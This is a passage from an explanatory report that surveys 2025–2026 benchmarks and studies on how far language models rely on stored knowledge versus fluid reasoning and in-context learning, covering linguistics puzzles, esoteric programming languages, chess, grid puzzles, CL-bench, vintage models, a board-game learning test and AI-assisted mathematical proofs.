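The swaps have to preserve the pattern that the solver needs to find. The Turkish ending for "without" is -siz when the word's last vowel is e or i and -suz when it is o or u, so *ev* (house) gives *evsiz* (homeless) and *tuz* (salt) gives *tuzsuz* (unsalted). If we exchange the pair e, i with the pair o, u and replace the consonants too, these words might become *oktup* and *miptip*. The ending still changes with the preceding vowel, so a solver can find the rule, but knowing Turkish no longer helps. Scrambling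 the vowels without keeping the pairs together would have made the pattern much harder to find.

The best models' scores fell from about 0.59 out of 1 on the original puzzles to 0.48 on the disguised ones. GPT-5 did best on the disguised puzzles, scoring 0.81 at the easiest level and less than 0.31 at the hardest. Its overall score falls to 0.29 if only the worst result among the disguises counts, so it often solved a puzzle in one disguise and failed in another. Reasoning helped considerably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 on disguised puzzles with extended thinking and 0.30 without.

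Some of the drop clearly comes from lost knowledge. On the harder puzzles, the drop was larger for languages with more speakers, which presumably have more text in the training data. The drops of 0.59 for Japanese and Finnish puzzles were among the largest. In another test, the researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzles. GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions, but only 2% of the disguised ones. For example, it could still translate "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) describes a more detailed version of this check, which deletes individual examples and records which questions depend on them.

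Memorised answers don't explain the drop well. Khouja and colleagues also tested a few models on five puzzles from the 2025 competition before they were online, and the disguise lowered scores by a similar amount. The models had apparently learned something about the languages rather than the answers to these puzzles.

The researchers also gave six of the easier puzzles to 172 people, each of whom saw either the original or a disguised version. People did 5.7% worse with the disguise, probably because the text looked so strange. Reasoning models did 5.8% worse on the same puzzles, so the added difficulty alone could explain almost all of their drop, without any effect from lost knowledge. The average drop for all models was larger, from 0.45 to 0.37. However, the comparison with people covers only easier puzzles, and the link between the drop and a language's number of speakers was clearest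 on the hard ones.

Khouja and colleagues doubt that tokenization explains why models score lower on disguised puzzles than on the originals. They put a dash between every two letters so that the model had to read them separately. Its score on the disguised puzzles did not improve, going from 5.0% to 4.5%, but its score on the originals fell from 8.7% to 5.1%, so most of the gap disappeared. That could mean that familiar words are easier to process as tokens, or that the model no longer recognised the words. The experiment used an older model, Aya-23-35B, whose scores were so low that they are weak evidence about current models.

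GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the gap may well have narrowed since. Reasoning models already dropped less than other models on the puzzles that people tried.

### Ordinary programs in strange languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) found a much bigger drop. They gave five models 80 short programming problems, such as adding two numbers or checking that brackets match. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. The researchers then asked for the same programs in five esoteric languages, which hardly anyone uses for real work. GitHub has about 685,000 projects tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck, and 11 tagged Shakespeare, a language whose programs read like the script of a play.

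Every model received the documentation for the language, but the best score in any of the five languages was 11.2%. GPT-5.4 achieved this in Befunge-98, which lays instructions out on a grid, after up to five rounds of running its program and correcting the errors. No model solved any problem in Whitespace, where only spaces, tabs and line breaks count. Adding three worked examples to the documentation raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points. In an earlier test, *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python. The models apparently made better use of examples when the new language resembled one they knew.

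The kinds of mistakes GPT-5.4 made varied by language. In the three rarest languages, 70–100% of its programs were not valid code. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, it more often wrote programs that ran but gave the wrong output.

The trouble with this comparison is that Brainfuck would be a difficult language even if everyone used it. It has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their values one step at a time. Here are two programs that print the letter A:

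```
Python       print("A")
Brainfuck    ++++++++[>++++++++<-]>+.
```

The Brainfuck program puts 8 in one cell, uses a loop to add 8 to the next cell eight times, adds 1, and prints character number 65. Someone who learned all eight commands in a morning could still need an afternoon to write a program that sorts a list. Sharma and Chopra point out that all five languages can in principle express any program, but that doesn't make the programs equally hard to write. They also had no comparison group of human programmers.

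Three months later, GPT-5.4 did far better under different conditions. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let models work as coding agents that could edit files, run programs without limit, and submit up to three solutions to each problem. GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems in four of the five languages, including all of those in Whitespace. Claude Opus 4.6, which was not in the earlier test, solved 86.9%. Kimi K2.5, the only other model in both tests, solved 11.3%.

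| Conditions in Brainfuck | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation only, one attempt | 2.5% | – |
| Up to five rounds of feedback | 6.2% | – |
| Coding agent, writing Brainfuck directly | 36% | 34% |
| Coding agent, any method | 99% | 80% |

The agents succeeded mostly by writing Python programs that generated the Brainfuck code, although nobody had suggested this. On one easy problem, Opus wrote a 1,884-character program by hand, and it failed the tests. Opus then wrote a generator whose 24,500-character output passed. In Python, it could name memory cells and reuse working code instead of keeping track of everything while typing symbols. Other languages also worked. GPT-5.4 solved 79 of the 80 problems when it wrote its generators in Python or Rust, and 77 when it wrote them in JavaScript.

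This partly supports the ARC Prize Foundation's view that models adapt by using domain knowledge, since the agents relied on their extensive practice in familiar languages. But a good human programmer would do the same, and working out this strategy for an unfamiliar language is a reasonable example of adapting. The agents still solved about a third of the problems when they had to write Brainfuck directly, so much of the improvement comes from being able to test and revise their work.

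Two of the weaker agents improved far more when given code than when given a description of the strategy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems, and still 12 after Sharma and colleagues described the strategy to it. When they gave it a small library of Python functions for generating Brainfuck, with no solved problems, it solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the description and to 53 with the library, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never solved more than 7. This resembles the experiment with invented string functions, in which a model could combine operations in new ways once it knew the operations.

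The drop had nearly disappeared for GPT-5.4 with tools by June 2026, before either GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 was released. These results don't measure how well later models can write code in such languages by hand.

### Chess positions from no real game

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Trapped in the Past?*, used chess to separate crystallized from fluid intelligence in language models. Players have recorded the common openings millions of times, but after a few moves most games reach a position that has never occurred before. The researchers prepared 500 positions of each of three kinds:

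- **Common:** each had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of 2.7 million games between strong players.
- **Unusual:** a program made random legal moves from the start of a game. The results were absent from the database but still looked like the early part of a game.
- **Novel:** a program scattered two kings and up to ten other pieces per side over the board at random.

Each model received the position as a line of text and had to name the best move. The chess program Stockfish then calculated how much value the move lost, in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). A move that loses less than 10 centipawns is practically perfect, and one that loses well over 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counted as a loss of 1,000, the same as being checkmated.

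The table shows the average loss and, in brackets, the share of moves that were legal. Only the model in the last row used a substantial amount of reasoning.

| Model | Common | Unusual | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 648 (37%) | 893 (18%) | 989 (4%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 (86%) | 514 (72%) | 849 (32%) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 56 (97%) | 441 (79%) | 838 (35%) |
| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 9 (100%) | 70 (100%) | 287 (88%) |

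These figures come from moves that the models wrote as start and end squares. Standard chess notation gave similar results.

Without much reasoning, the models made mostly illegal moves in novel positions, and their legal moves were no better on average than random legal moves. Newer models improved mainly in familiar positions. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 68% in common positions, 14% in unusual ones and 1% in novel ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 showed the same pattern at their lowest reasoning settings, with illegal moves in more than half of the novel positions. A limit on answer length inflated Claude's rate of illegal moves, but the rate was still 54% when the researchers excluded truncated answers.

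With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made no illegal moves in common or unusual positions. In novel positions, its loss fell by about two-thirds but was still nearly three pawns per move. The model wrote about 17,000 tokens on average for a strange position, compared with 3,400 for a common one.

Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mostly amplifies memorised knowledge. They divide the percentage by which reasoning cut the loss by the number of tokens it used. In their main analysis, 1,000 tokens cut the loss by 22.5% in common positions, 7.2% in unusual ones and 3.8% in novel ones. But this measure is bound to favour easy positions, because a loss can't fall by more than 100%, and a position that needs five times as many tokens will therefore look inefficient. The order is reversed when the gain is measured in centipawns, where the table implies about 13 per 1,000 tokens in common positions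 and 33 in novel ones. Neither calculation is clearly the right one, so the support for their conclusion is weak.

The novel positions were also harder because the player to move was in check in 54% of them, compared with 0.4% of the common ones. Being in check makes most otherwise legal moves illegal. In novel positions, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves 22% of the time when it was in check, but only 0.9% of the time when it wasn't. It could evidently apply the rules of chess to arrangements of pieces unlike any real game, but it was particularly weak at dealing with check.

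The quality of the moves is harder to judge. Lc0, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, made no illegal moves, but its average loss also rose from 4 in common positions to 54 in novel ones. Either the novel positions are harder or they were unfamiliar to Lc0 too. The researchers accept that people might also choose worse moves on such boards, and they had no human players for comparison. They consider the illegal moves better evidence because the rules are the same in every position, and a player who needs longer to check a move should still follow them.

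The title suggests that models are trapped in the past, which fits models that answer almost at once but fits GPT-5 with reasoning much less well. GPT-5 with reasoning still shows a large drop, but the researchers did not test the 2026 models with long reasoning, so the drop may be smaller in models released since August 2025.

### More abstract rules, and explicit help with simple ones

*Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) varied how abstract a task was rather than how familiar. Its test, DRE-Bench, contains 36 kinds of grid puzzle at four levels, taken from a psychological theory of what makes such puzzles hard. A program generates many versions of each puzzle, for example by changing how far an object moves, from 1 to 30 cells. The table shows four of the 11 models tested.

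| Level | Rules about | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Size, number, shape | 51% | 59% | 62% | 58% |
| Spatial | Moving, rotating, mirroring | 10% | 58% | 59% | 63% |
| Sequential | Categories, sorting, planning | 8% | 44% | 29% | 36% |
| Conceptual | Gravity, reflection, expansion | 0% | 8% | 3% | 1% |

Yang and colleagues see the decline as evidence that the models lacked genuine fluid intelligence. The decline is steep, and longer reasoning didn't prevent it. On planning puzzles, o1 took more time as the number of steps grew but still failed. However, the higher levels also need longer solutions, so we can't infer from the decline how much the models relied on knowledge. The conceptual puzzles require more stored knowledge than the others. A model that can explain gravity in words but can't apply it to a grid lacks something other than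 factual knowledge.

Comparisons within one level are more informative. Moving an object left requires the same reasoning as moving it up, yet Claude 3.7 was right on 82% of upward moves and 48% of leftward ones. Some models, such as o3-mini, did better at sideways moves. The direction would hardly matter to a person, but it might matter to a model that reads the grid row by row as text, so scores probably depend on how the puzzle is presented as well as on its rule.

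All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-6.2 solves 95.8% of ARC-AGI-2, so the best models probably no longer score close to zero on gravity.

Researchers can also add knowledge instead of removing it. In *From Reasoning to Generalization*, Lei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2025) gave models explicit Core Knowledge priors for the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Ordinary image-processing software first listed the objects in each grid and their positions. If the model couldn't write a program that fitted the examples, it received further descriptions of shapes, spatial relations and numbers, and then guidance on choosing an action such as moving or recolouring.

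| Model | Without added priors | With added priors |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 30.75% | 35.00% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 16.75% | 21.75% |
| QwQ-32B | 14.25% | 21.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 7.75% | 12.75% |

Every model gained around five points, so the models had not been making full use of these simple notions. But most of the puzzles they had failed remained unsolved, which suggests that missing priors were only a small part of the problem. Some of the gain may not have come from knowledge, because a list of objects with exact coordinates spares the model from having to read the grid, which was a serious obstacle for models at the time. The system could also try several ways of dividing a grid into objects, which may have given it extra chances to succeed.

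Lei and colleagues noticed that o3-mini often solved puzzles without using the concept of an object. When a shape had to move down one cell, for example, the model's program moved it by copying each row of the grid into the row below. By late 2026 the best models could solve nearly all of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without any added priors.

### Do familiar and unfamiliar scores rise together?

If a single ability explained all these results, models that did well on familiar tasks would also tend to do well on unfamiliar ones. Psychologists study this in people with factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions that could explain the correlations among many test scores. Sharma and colleagues tested six coding agents, whose results can be used for a rough comparison in models. LiveCodeBench tests ordinary programming.

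| Agent | LiveCodeBench | Esoteric languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.7% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.1% | 99.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.9% | 11.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.1% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 81.5% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.2% | 24.7% |

Five of the agents score within about three points of each other on ordinary programming, but their scores in esoteric languages range from 11% to almost 100%. The correlation between the two sets of scores is only 0.42. Scores in esoteric languages correlate more strongly with two other tests of familiar work. The correlation is 0.71 with SWE-Bench Verified, where agents fix real bugs in Python projects, and 0.86 with Terminal-Bench 2.0, where they carry out tasks on a computer. These stronger correlations may reflect skill at working with tools over a long session rather than fluid intelligence. Six agents are far too few for a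 factor analysis, and adding a few more could change any of these correlations a lot.

Changes over time also suggest that the models' ability has more than one dimension. Larger base models knew more but did barely better on ARC-AGI-1. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning played much better than GPT-4o in common chess positions, but barely better in novel ones.

Even a large factor analysis would be harder to interpret for models than for people. A company that spends more on training tends to improve its model's knowledge and reasoning together, so a single strong factor might just reflect the budget. Models from the same company also share data and methods, so they are less independent than a random sample of people. Comparing one model with itself at different reasoning settings avoids both problems. GPT-5 presumably has the same weights, and so the same stored knowledge, at every setting. But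 more reasoning cut its average loss by 46 centipawns in common chess positions and by 551 in novel ones.

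## Can models learn and use a subject that was not in their training?

Most of the experiments so far tested whether a model can reason without familiar knowledge. Acquiring the missing knowledge quickly and then reasoning with it is a separate ability. A new employee at an insurance company, for example, learns the claims rules from the manual rather than deducing them, and can soon judge a claim unlike any in the manual.

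A model's dependence on domain knowledge matters less if the model can learn a new subject by reading. A model that reasons well only in domains it knows, but can learn a new one in a few minutes of reading, could still work in most established fields, because most have textbooks or manuals. It would be unable to work only where nobody has written the knowledge down. If it learns badly from what it reads, its developers have to prepare it for each field in advance.

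### Translating from a grammar book

Kalamang is a small Indonesian language with virtually no presence on the web. In 2023 Tanzer and colleagues used it for a test called Machine Translation from One Book. A model receives a grammar of Kalamang, a word list and 375 sentences with English translations, and must translate new sentences. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) lists the test among several with long inputs. *Cartridges* (2025), which used the test to study compact ways of storing long documents, describes the full text of the book and extracts of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens.

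The grammar explains the language's rules and includes translated example sentences. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) compared how Google's Gemini translated with only the examples, only the rest of the book, or both. In seven sentences the researchers examined closely, Gemini sometimes conveyed the general meaning but missed individual words. For one sentence, the examples helped it with the grammar more than the explanations did. For another, Gemini came close to "coconut leaves" only when it had the examples alone, but it then missed "one hundred", which it got right from the rest of the book.

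Seven sentences are too few to show which part of a grammar book teaches a model more. But learning only from the examples would be a narrower achievement than learning from the explanations, because a model can often translate a new sentence by adapting a similar one, whereas using an explanation means applying a general statement to a particular case. Later experiments with esoteric programming languages also hinted that models are weaker at using explanations, since some agents gained far more from working code than from a description of a good strategy.

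### New rules, procedures and facts

For *CL-bench* (2026), Dou, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent and Fudan University had experts write 500 sets of documents containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have. The experts invented some of it, altered real material such as historical events or scientific definitions, and took the rest from recent or obscure sources. A model receives one set and several tasks that depend on it. The average input is about 10,000 tokens. The table shows the share of tasks that models solved in each category.

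| Category | Example of what the documents contain | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | The legal system of a fictional country | 25% | 18% |
| Rule systems | The syntax of a new programming language | 24% | 17% |
| Procedures | A manual for an unfamiliar product | 24% | 19% |
| Discovery and simulation | Measurements of electrons in a magnetic field | 18% | 12% |

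The ten reasoning models solved 17.2% of the 1,899 tasks on average, and GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%. Without the documents, a model solved under 1%, so it had to use them. But a model could know a subject well and still fail without the documents, so this doesn't prove that every subject was new to the models. Any current model knows a lot about electrons in magnetic fields, and one task asks for the budget of a *Star Wars* film as stated in a particular document.

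The scoring also makes models look like worse learners than they are. Tasks have an average of 16.6 requirements, and an answer counts only if it meets all of them. If a model had an independent 90% chance of meeting each requirement, it would meet all of them about 17% of the time (0.9^16.6), which is almost exactly the average score. Real failures tend to occur together, so we can't conclude that the models met 90% of the requirements, but a model can learn most of the material and still score low.

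Some failures had little to do with learning. About 35% of GPT-5.1's failed answers broke instructions about format. More seriously, 55% ignored something in the documents and 62% misused something in them (many answers did both). In one task, the documents described software for controlling delivery drones, and the user demanded a nonexistent function for overriding safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused, but its alternative plan left out a mandatory request for airspace and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination, so it met only two of the four requirements.

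*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) examined about 17,500 of the experts' requirements and traced 95.5% of them to the task or the documents, mostly to explicit statements. This is evidence that the experts did not generally penalise models for omitting things the documents never mentioned. The paper also tested twelve existing methods for helping models learn from documents, but these brought only limited gains over giving the model the full text.

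Longer reasoning didn't help much either, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% at low effort to 23.7% at high effort. Reasoning made far more difference in unfamiliar chess positions, perhaps because a player can work out a good move from the rules, whereas no amount of reasoning can recover an invented law that was overlooked. This comparison was also weaker than the one in chess, because the low setting already includes some reasoning.

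Dou and colleagues conclude that inferring laws from data is harder for models than applying stated rules. The category averages fit this, but some of the detailed results don't. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the inference tasks based on experimental data, more than it solved in any of the other three categories. Tasks based on observational data and simulated environments lowered the inference average. The inference category also had the longest inputs, and the models generally did worse as inputs got longer.

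By July 2026 the reported scores had barely changed. Tencent reported 24.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 23.8% for its own model, Hy3, according to *混元3正式版拿了高分，腾讯全家桶可以放心用了* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 字母榜. Top scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose steeply over roughly the same period. The scores come from different models, but the contrast suggests that getting better at grid puzzles does not automatically make models better at using unfamiliar documents. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out later and may do much better.

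Untidy material seems to be harder still. Epoch AI's *CL-bench Life* describes a companion test that uses everyday messages, fragmented notes and records of people's activities. Hy3 solved 17.0% of the tasks in that test. *CLBench-V* extended the idea to documents with images, and the best of six models scored 0.28.

### Models trained only on old text

A model given a description of an invented programming language has already been trained on dozens of real ones. To test learning with less prior knowledge, researchers can train a "vintage" model only on text from before a chosen date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest one they knew of, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. Similar projects include Ranke-4B, Mr. Chatterbox and Machina Mirabilis.

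Levine and colleagues tested whether such models could learn Python, which appeared about 60 years after their training data ends. They put a few Python functions in the prompt and asked the models to write new ones, allowing 100 attempts at each problem. They also tested modern models with the same architecture, trained on web text that included code.

The vintage models did far worse than their twins, although larger vintage models solved slightly more problems. All the vintage models' correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed "+ 5" to "- 5". Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but with 100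 attempts a model could also find a one-character change by luck.

Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, writes that a smart person from the 1930s could learn Python without any problem, but talkie "can't, not really". Sloan is surely right about the person, since the first people to program electronic computers had grown up without them. But they had months to learn and could find their mistakes by running their programs, while talkie had a few examples and no feedback.

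Talkie is also a weak model for reasons unrelated to its cut-off date. Its developers had to train it on scanned books and newspapers, which contain transcription errors. In their experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, or 70% as efficiently after simple cleaning. They also did not train talkie to reason at length. Modern base models adapt poorly too, so talkie's failure is little evidence about what a large reasoning model with the same cut-off could learn. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues were training a larger vintage model, comparable to GPT-3.

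Keeping later knowledge out of the training data is also difficult, because old books can have modern introductions and some documents carry the wrong date. Levine and colleagues filtered their data for anachronisms, but an earlier version of talkie had still learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version had learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. A few leaked pages about computers would hardly affect the Python result, because the models did so badly anyway, but such leaks would matter a great deal if a vintage model made an impressive discovery.

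### Could a model from 1911 derive general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed such a discovery as a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911, then see whether it could independently derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," Hassabis said, according to the Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, published in February 2026.

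A system that passed would still have relied on existing knowledge. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and had argued that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite match Newton's theory. The system would need to know all of this extremely well. Passing would therefore be consistent with the view that a model's reasoning depends on domain knowledge, but it would show that a model can depend on that knowledge and still reach ideas that were not in its training data.

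The test would have to rule out help from the model's developers. General relativity would be new to the model but not to them, so in Chollet's terms, success would show system-centric rather than developer-aware generalization. The developers might choose prompts that point towards curved space. If the model produced 10,000 theories and the developers picked the one that matched Einstein's, they would have supplied much of the answer. To pass convincingly, the model would have to select the theory itself, for instance by using it to calculate Mercury's orbit and finding that the result fits observations.

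Failing this test would be very weak evidence that a model can't learn a new subject, because nearly every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it too, and they could learn new subjects. A model might also fail because far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, and much of it is badly transcribed.

An easier version would test learning more directly. Developers could give the 1911 model a textbook on general relativity and set it problems that the book does not solve. Many physics students can do this, so a failure would be informative. The model could also partly succeed at this test, whereas Hassabis's version requires one of the greatest discoveries in physics.

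### Context, notes and weights

A system needs somewhere to store what it has learned. Suppose a model that prepares reports for a company learns that one client wants all measurements in metric units. If this information is only in the model's context, the model can use the exact wording immediately, but the information is lost when the conversation ends. The context also has a maximum length, and models may fail to use information in it well before it is full.

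The model could instead write a note in a file. The note will still be there on Tuesday, and people can read and correct it. But the model has to identify on Monday that the information is worth keeping, then open the right file on Tuesday and apply it. A note is usually shorter than the experience it describes, so it can also leave out a detail that matters later.

Developers could also train the information into the weights so that the model needs no reminder. This may be the only good way to keep a skill that is hard to put into words. However, Dou and colleagues point out that such training is expensive and can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones. A model that serves many companies also should not apply one client's preferences to all of them. Test-time training largely avoids these problems, but only because its changes are temporary.

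In 2026 the evidence on notes was mixed. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* tests systems on sequences of related tasks in which earlier experience should help with later ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got an average reward of 0.196 when it learned directly from its context and 0.132 when it used a notepad. GPT-5.4 got 0.189 and 0.104 respectively. Both models apparently lost useful information when they wrote notes, though the differences could also partly reflect how well each system's designers had set up the notepad.

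### Getting better at a board game

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether models improve with practice at *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure board game about exploring a wilderness. In *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, a model has the rulebook and plays the opening part of the game ten times, which takes an experienced person two to four hours per playthrough. The model has to discover 21 objectives, and its score is the better of its last two playthroughs. The system summarises the conversation when it gets too long, so the model can reliably keep specific information only by writing notes.

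A high score alone would not show learning, because a strong model might play well from the start. Epoch AI therefore also ran each model with only two playthroughs, told it to score as highly as possible right away, and subtracted this result from its score after ten playthroughs. In July 2026, the differences were indistinguishable from zero or negative, so the eight extra playthroughs had not measurably improved the models' scores. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two in one version of the experiment, and other leading models gained two or three.

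Starting with GPT-6 Astra, the best models' average scores have also been higher than the median person's. Epoch AI compared the models with 13 people who learned the game through a similar text interface and were paid for up to 60 hours. The best of them achieved all 21 objectives, and leading models have occasionally matched top human play.

Part of Astra's initial success came from one card that let it avoid much of the game's planning around travel and fatigue. The best human player had also exploited the card, while earlier models had used it without making full use of its potential. Epoch AI then banned the card to measure broader learning. The ban is sensible for comparing models, although finding the card's best use was a good example of working out an unfamiliar game.

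An outside audit of the test in July criticised the models for leaving contradictions in their notes and filling them with anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. The auditors suggested making the models reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it regards keeping useful notes as part of the ability it wants to measure, but it accepts that better software might have helped the models learn more.

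The best way to keep information also varied by model. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, when the system summarised its conversation earlier, at 250,000 tokens, so keeping more of the original history made its play worse. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower under the same setting.

### Can models learn on the job?

Continual learning means learning all the time, as people do, rather than only when developers train a new version every few months. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI* lists it among the abilities Hassabis considers missing. In an interview with CMSWire, Hassabis called learning "almost a defining feature" of AGI. The interviewer objected that current models have a "goldfish brain". They can search the internet and figure things out, but the underlying model doesn't change.

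One could argue from this that models cannot learn on the job. An employee improves over months, partly by picking up things that nobody has written down. A model with fixed weights starts each conversation without that experience, and notes can only give it facts. Similarly, a surgeon who forgot every operation overnight and read a diary each morning would not become as skilled as one who remembered.

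One reply is that an employer cares whether the work improves, not where the improvement is stored. Claude Opus 5.5 got better at *Earthborne Rangers* while its weights stayed the same. A model can save methods as well as facts, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote programs for ARC-AGI-3 games. The unqualified claim that models cannot learn on the job is therefore false.

The argument still applies to skills that are hard to write down. A radiologist who has seen 50,000 scans may recognise a tumour without being able to list the signs, and written notes would not give a beginner the same ability. More notes also mean more text for a model to search and apply, and the models tested on CL-bench often overlooked instructions in documents of ordinary length. Developers can train the next version of a model on records of such work. This can teach skills that notes can't, but it takes months and the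 company must have the records.

The 2026 tests covered hours or days of work at most, so they can't show whether a model would keep improving over a year in the same job. Models gained little more from 18 playthroughs of *Earthborne Rangers* than from ten. But Epoch AI stopped running the 18-playthrough version in September, before the release of Opus 5.5, and most of the models it had tested by then had learned almost nothing from the first ten playthroughs.

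## Do solved open problems show more than knowledge and search?

A model that learns a subject from a manual depends on someone having written down what it needs. Nobody has written down the solution to an open problem, so a model that solves one must have gone beyond its training data in some way. In 2026, models did most of the work on proofs of several famous conjectures, including the Riemann hypothesis. The models' developers didn't know the solutions either, so in Chollet's terms this is developer-aware generalization. This kind of generalization is hard to establish with grid puzzles, because companies can generate so many similar puzzles for their models to practice on.

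But these results also fit ARC Prize's claim that models can reliably automate a domain if they have good knowledge coverage of it and their answers can be checked automatically. Models train on a vast amount of written mathematics, and a program can check a formal proof, which spells out every step in a strict logical language.

One of the solved problems, the cycle double cover conjecture, concerns networks in which no single link holds two parts together. It states that we can always choose closed loops so that every link belongs to exactly two of them. On a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces are such loops, because each edge borders two faces. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol proved this for all such networks. GPT-5.6 did badly in the official test on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but the same model did very well on the public games with a better harness. That makes the contrast between the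 proof and the official test weaker evidence that models depend on domain knowledge, even though the model knew a lot of graph theory and nothing about the games.

Search alone can't explain the proofs either. Suppose a proof uses five techniques from a list of 1,000, in the right order. There are 1,000⁵ = 10¹⁵ possible sequences, and a program that tested a million per second would need about 32 years to try them all. Real proofs have far more steps. A model that finds one must be good at judging which steps are promising, and that judgement could come from reading many proofs, from fluid intelligence, or from both. To tell how far a model went beyond what it knew, we have to look at which ideas in its proof were new.

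### Finishing what mathematicians had started

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that some quantity such as its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The same question applies to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction.

In September 2026, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved blowup for the Euler equations and several others when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) explained that their proof, which had significant AI input, extends a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa:

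1. Start with a known flow and add small, rapidly varying ripples in one place.
2. The slower part of the flow amplifies the ripples exponentially, while the ripples barely affect the slower part.
3. Just before the blowup, the ripples take over the motion.
4. Add still finer ripples and repeat.

Earlier work with this method needed a less smooth force. Tao called the new proof a remarkable achievement, but people had invented the basic method.

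Two months later, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Tao writes that the proof follows one of the routes mathematicians had expected. A computer first finds an approximate solution that repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller scales. Rigorous estimates then show that an exact solution exists close to it. This proof fits "knowledge and search" best of those discussed here, because mathematicians already knew the route but nobody had managed to complete it.

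### Old ideas with a new connection

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from a well-understood set, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers, and if the hypothesis is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to the expected number.

An unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August 2026 and failed. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), it did improve a related result by drawing on earlier research. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie where Riemann predicted, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, in Scientific American, pointed out that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before.

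In October OpenAI released 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which says only that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function stay some fixed distance from the edges of the strip in which they can lie. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that most consequences of the full hypothesis follow from this weaker form.

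According to *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) in Quanta Magazine, the AI's proof needed no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that such a proof would. Alexander Dunn of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Some of its techniques came from Dunn and Radziwiłł.

Chollet credited o3 with some fluid intelligence for combining existing pieces in new ways. The quasi-Riemann proof meets that standard without any new concept, so the lack of one doesn't show that models only reuse knowledge. The people who had developed some of the pieces had not seen how to combine them, so the model can't simply have retrieved the combination.

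Knowledge may still have given the model a large advantage. A connection between two branches of mathematics can go unnoticed because hardly anyone knows both well, and a model has trained on far more papers than a specialist could read. We can't tell from the proof how much this breadth helped.

### What was new in the Riemann proof?

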